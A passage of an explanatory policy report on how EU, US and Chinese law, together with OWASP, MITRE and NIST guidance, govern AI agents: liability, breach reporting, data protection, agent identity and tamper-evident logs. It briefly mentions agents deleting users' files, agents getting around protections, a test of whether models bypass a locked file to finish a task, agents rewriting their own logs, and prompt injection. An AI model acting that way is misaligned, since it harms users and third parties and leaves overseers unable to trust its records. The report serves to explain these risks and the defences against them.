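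If an agent deletes a client's bank statements with no attacker involved, the user's professional liability policy should pay the client's claim, provided the user was liable and the policy has no AI exclusion. Nobody is likely to pay for the time the user spends requesting new copies from the bank.

If the accountant has no insurance and few savings, the client may win his claim and still collect little. Professional and cyber policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force, and a thief can keep a copy of a passport for years before using it. If the accountant has retired and let her insurance lapse by then, the client may be able to claim only from her personally.

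## What laws and standards require before harm occurs

A client whose passport has leaked may wait years for compensation and never get it, so it is better to prevent the leak. To help prevent such harm, some laws require a business to limit access to personal data, for example, or a developer to report a flaw that criminals are using. Few of these laws mention agents. Most documents that discuss agents in detail are advice, which no regulator can enforce, although a court may use it to judge whether a company was careless.

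### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but it has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its views preliminary and is seeking outside help to evaluate the safety of agents.

The EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The table shows the main dates for agents, including one from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

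| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI; Commission's power to enforce the duties on model makers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August |
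| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws regulate |

The makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and protect the system against attack. An agent with broad permissions needs these protections, but the makers of most office agents will not have to provide them. A stand-alone system is high-risk because of its intended use, such as choosing job applicants or assessing people's credit. An agent that can open every file on an accountant's laptop is not high-risk if its purpose is to sort mail and pay bills.

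That could change if she used the agent to rank applicants for an assistant's job. She might then take on the duties of a high-risk system's maker, because the Act transfers them to anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. She might have those duties even if she made the final hiring decision herself. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status.

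The EU already requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI agent, unless that is obvious. If Matt Robb had been selling his keyboard in the EU, this rule should have ensured that the buyer knew he was writing to Muse. It would not have covered the sister whose Signal message Muse read, because Muse never wrote to her.

The Act places heavier duties on the makers of the most capable models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". A model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards this label. The makers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Since August the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules don't cover harm as small as an agent deleting a folder on one laptop.

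The Commission has begun to use its powers, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size can question a few large developers but could hardly inspect every agent on sale. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what the companies declare about themselves.

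### Flaws that criminals are using

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices on the EU market. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives these deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem;
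- a full notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident.

The reports go through one website to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The website opened on the day the duty began, according to *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026), an article in the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The reporting form had no field for when the manufacturer learned of the flaw, although the deadlines run from that moment.

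A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration does not qualify, so most of the 470 OpenClaw advisories would probably not have required a report. A criminal's use of prompt injection might require one, because the Act defines a vulnerability broadly as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A manufacturer could reply that every language model has this weakness, so another successful attack by email gives it nothing new to report.

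The Act clearly covers a local agent that a company sells. It also covers servers that a product needs in order to work, which probably includes those behind Muse's phone app. It generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through an ordinary browser.

ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says open-source stewards, organisations that support free software without selling it, must also report to the extent that they take part in development. OpenClaw's foundation is probably a steward. Regulators cannot fine stewards under the Act, which weakens the foundation's duty to report.

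The Act's full security requirements start in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers will then have to ship products with secure default settings and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. A company that sold a product based on OpenClaw 2.0 would struggle to justify leaving the sandbox off by default. The foundation would not have to meet that standard if it remained a steward.

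### Who controls an agent's use of personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, has applied since 2018. It puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. An AI agent is only the means of processing, so it can't be a controller or a processor.

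*Agentic artificial intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), recommends working out each party's data-protection role by imagining the same job done without an AI agent. A company might have an office assistant arrange its business trips, or it might hire a travel agency. The assistant is part of the company, while the agency is a processor, meaning it processes data on the company's behalf. If the company replaces the agency with another firm's AI agent, that firm is also a processor.

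By this reasoning, a European accountant who uses a cloud agent remains responsible for her clients' data, and the developer is usually her processor. She needs a contract that restricts what the developer does with the data. If the developer decides to use the data for its own purposes, such as training models, it becomes a controller for that use. When she handles payroll, she is often a processor herself, working for the client who employs the staff, and would need that client's authorisation before passing payslips to a cloud agent.

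An agent can also change these relationships without her noticing. AEPD warns that an agent might accept a website's terms or give consent on the user's behalf just to get information. AEPD therefore advises controllers to decide in advance which services an agent may use, and not to let it give consent without some control.

The GDPR requires controllers to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose. In the AEPD's example, a company that wants to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. The same principle would count against giving the accountant's agent all thirty client folders when it is working on one client's tax return.

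The GDPR, unlike the rules on exploited flaws, clearly covers an agent's own mistakes. A personal data breach includes accidental loss and disclosure, so it can happen without an intruder. If an agent sends a tax return to the wrong client, the controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours unless the mistake is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. But the GDPR protects only information about people, so a company whose agent destroys its stock records may not have breached any duty under it.

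The GDPR also exempts people who use an agent for purely personal purposes, but it does not exempt the developer. In Europe, the woman whose agent read her sister's message would probably have had no duties under the GDPR, but Meta would have. Regulators' dealings with developers are therefore especially important for people who, like the sister, never chose to use an agent.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large American technology companies for the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) says people who write to an agent's user probably don't know about the agent. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that agents or similar tools extracted, but they promised not to after the commission told them this would break the GDPR. The statement covers only training, so it doesn't settle when an agent may read other people's messages.

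Other regulators are at an earlier stage. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about cases in which agents got around protections, and opened a six-week call for evidence on agents in October. Its director of technology regulation said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). In February the Dutch authority had warned against using OpenClaw because of the risk of data breaches and account takeovers (PPC Land, *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse*). The warning is advice, but a Dutch business that ignored it would find it harder to persuade the authority that its security was adequate.

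### American powers and standards

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone suffers a loss.

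A developer that promised users full control over an agent's access could face a deception claim if the agent could gain access in ways users didn't control. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deceptive practices. It first obtains an order, then seeks penalties if the company violates it. Meta could face penalties sooner than most developers because a 2020 FTC order already governs its privacy practices.

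A more specific FTC regulation, the Safeguards Rule, binds many accountants because it treats businesses that prepare tax returns as financial institutions. They must log authorised users' activity and limit those users to the customer information they need for their work, which is close to making least privilege a legal duty. The rule protects individuals' information, so it would cover a client's personal tax return but not a company's accounts. "Authorised users" refers to people, so applying the rule to an agent that works under the accountant's own login would require some interpretation. Even so, the accountant would struggle to justify giving software more access than a human assistant.

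State laws fill some gaps. Every state requires businesses to notify people about certain data breaches, and several require reasonable security. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than the PocketOS deletion caused.

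The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, writes guidance that private companies may adopt or ignore. In early 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for agents, including their identity and security. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) set out principles for the systems that manage those identities in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Both are blog posts, so companies can't yet certify products against them. They could still matter later because buyers often write NIST's finished standards into contracts.

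### China's warnings and general laws

Chinese authorities responded early to the risks of OpenClaw. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that poorly configured installations could expose users to attacks and data leaks. In March Bloomberg reported that the authorities had told government agencies and state-run companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. At about the same time, a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies for businesses that built on the program.

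General laws also bind companies that offer agents in mainland China. Under rules from 2021, the maker of a network product must report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited it, so the rules cover many more flaws than the European duty does. Security researchers have objected that this gives the state early access to flaws it could exploit itself. China's personal-information law requires separate consent for sensitive data when a company relies on consent, so one broad "Allow" at installation would be a weak basis for reading someone's medical letters. The authorities can enforce these laws much more easily against Chinese companies that sell versions of OpenClaw than against a foreign foundation.

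Hong Kong has its own privacy law. Its privacy commissioner has issued an advisory statement, like the Dutch warning, that OpenClaw and similar tools may request extensive system permissions, according to *Beware of agentic AI security risks*, a notice from the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

### Lists, codes and published tests

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common web flaws, published a list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. They are:

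- hijacking of the agent's goal;
- misuse of its tools;
- abuse of identities and privileges;
- compromised add-ons and other components;
- unexpected execution of code;
- poisoned memory;
- insecure communication between agents;
- failures that spread from one system to another;
- exploitation of people's trust in the agent;
- agents that depart from their intended behaviour.

Security teams can use the list to review a design, and software companies use it to explain their products. Microsoft has matched the controls in its agent-building software to the ten risks. The list sets no minimum level of protection, so a company can address all ten risks and still have an agent that follows one in twenty planted instructions.

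ATLAS, a catalogue run by MITRE, describes techniques for attacking AI systems. Teams that test agents use it to plan attacks and to describe incidents in the same terms. MITRE's *Local AI Agent* technique covers attacks through agents on a user's own machine. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences, but its page for this technique does not yet link to any countermeasures.

Developers also write codes for their own models. THE Journal reported in September 2026 on Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which puts human control ahead of capability and of completing the task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must let a task fail rather than get around a rule to finish it. Outsiders could test whether a model lets the task fail, as Lim and Neo did with other companies' models in their locked-file experiment. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training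 and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft wrote the code and can weaken it, although the FTC might act if the company told customers that its models followed rules they did not.

Customers can compare such promises with test results only if developers publish the results, and at the end of 2025 few did. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined public information on 30 prominent agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. The developers of 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent's own behaviour. The survey covers only public information, so some of the other developers may have tested privately. It also predates Muse and dots.

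### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

If an agent uses the accountant's login to delete a folder, her cloud storage service records that she deleted it. If the agent makes a payment, her bank likewise records a payment from her account. These records correctly identify the login used, but not who made the decision. She may be unable to show that she did not delete the folder herself, and a client who suspects her of hiding a mistake can't rule it out. Repeating the task would not resolve the question, because the agent may act differently the second time. Jin and colleagues treat traceability, the ability to reconstruct who did what, as a problem separate from OpenClaw's security, privacy and ethical risks.

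An agent therefore needs its own identity. For most office work, the best arrangement is a token that names both the agent and the user, so that the storage service records "the filing agent, acting for the accountant". Microsoft's system for company agents already issues such tokens. An agent with only its own account is easy to distinguish from the user, but the record may not show whose instructions it was following.

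Giving agents separate identities creates more accounts to manage. AEPD warns that large numbers of machine accounts are hard to monitor and revoke, and an intruder could use a forgotten account that still has a valid token. If an agent showed the same identifier to every website, companies could also use it to track the user across sites. A different identifier for each service would prevent most of this tracking.

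The agent should also have no way to rewrite its own log. An agent with access to the command line can alter most files on the laptop, including a log stored there. One precaution is to link the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. If eᵢ is the log's i-th entry, the program stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's fingerprint. Anyone who alters entry 40 must then recalculate every fingerprint from the 40th onwards. An intruder in control of the laptop could do this, so a copy of the latest fingerprint has to be kept somewhere he can't reach. Even then, the method only reveals later changes. It can't show that an entry was true when the agent's software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything.

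Detailed logs are also a privacy risk. A complete record of the mail-sorting job would contain the clients' letters, so a thief who stole it could read them without breaking into the mailbox. The program could instead log only the time, the action and the file name, and keep the contents in a separate store for a few weeks. Replacing a passport number with its hash (a fingerprint computed from the number) is not enough to hide it, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a computer can quickly hash each one to find the match. Mixing a long random value into each hash prevents this, provided the program keeps that value secret and deletes it along with the contents.

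Hengesbaugh argues that companies can generally monitor AI agents without the notices and consultations that monitoring staff requires, because agents have no privacy rights. This is true of an agent working alone on a company's stock list, but much less so of one working in an employee's mailbox, where a log of the agent's activity also records the employee and everyone who writes to her. In Europe, the employer would still have to justify collecting that information. Hengesbaugh argues more convincingly that monitoring should be able to cut off access automatically, despite the risk of stopping legitimate work, because an attack through an agent can move too fast for a person to interrupt.

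### Who learns of an incident

The same leak can trigger several reports. If criminals exploited a flaw in an accountant's commercial agent to steal a copy of a European client's passport, the manufacturer would have to report the flaw and the accountant would have to report the data breach. Neither report is normally public. Secrecy protects the victim and can keep other criminals from learning of a flaw before it is fixed, but it also means researchers have to rely on news stories and incomplete databases.

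*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, lists ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for the AI systems concerned. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also suit those that deploy them.

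Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the advice leaves victims dangerously exposed. The advice asks companies to coordinate with affected parties, but a victim can't insist that they do. The agencies also define an incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. This definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not the theft of a client's passport by prompt injection, which an attacker directed. An organisation that counted only incidents that meet this definition would miss the attacks this accountant has most reason to fear.

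### The case against new rules

The GDPR, the FTC's powers and negligence law apply whether a person or a program does the work. In its comparison with a travel agency, Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, could assign most responsibilities without a special rule for agents, which supports the view that existing law is enough. A new statute might duplicate these duties and leave companies arguing about which law applies.

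Rules can also preserve a bad design. If a legislature had required in 2024 that agents show an approval prompt before every action, developers could not have replaced most prompts with the automatic checks that later worked better. A rule requiring complete resistance to prompt injection would effectively ban most useful agents if the AI Now Institute is right that developers cannot fix models' vulnerability to it.

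Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic. The cost of compliance is a fair concern, because large developers can afford lawyers more easily than small ones. But the duties Raposo criticizes do not apply to most office agents, so the criticism does not show that those agents face too many rules.

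These objections are strongest against rules that prescribe how to build an agent, and weaker against duties to keep a trustworthy record, let users withdraw access and report serious harm, because those duties leave the design to the developer. Existing law often can't be enforced without such records, since a regulator with ample power over a developer may still never learn that an agent sent someone's passport to a stranger.

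### Which duty covers which failure

The table covers the EU and the United States in December 2026 and leaves out claims for compensation, including those under the new product-liability directive. EU data-protection law appears in most rows because it applies whenever personal data is involved, whatever caused the harm.

| Failure | Main preventive duty | Who enforces it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
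| Prompt injection | EU: secure personal data; report exploited weaknesses. US: avoid unfair or deceptive security practices | Data-protection and product regulators; FTC | A required level of resistance, and clarity on when an injection counts as a reportable flaw |
| Software flaw | EU: report active exploitation now; meet full security requirements from December 2027. US: FTC's general powers | Product regulators; FTC | Fines for open-source stewards, and a general American duty to report flaws |
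| Malicious add-on | Criminal law binds its author. EU: manufacturers must check components they build in, from December 2027 | Police and prosecutors; product regulators | A clear duty to check add-ons in a free catalogue before users install them |
| Agent's own mistake | EU: protect personal data from accidental loss and disclosure. US: FTC's general powers | Data-protection regulators; FTC | Protection for business data that is not about people, and a duty to make deletions reversible |
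| Excessive access | EU: use only the personal data the task needs. US: Safeguards Rule for tax preparers and other financial businesses | Data-protection regulators; FTC | A duty on online services to offer narrow permissions that suit agents |
| Harm to a third party | EU: inform people and respect their data rights; disclose AI in conversations. US: state breach-notification laws | Data-protection and AI regulators; state attorneys general | A practical way for people to learn that someone else's agent reads their messages, and to object |
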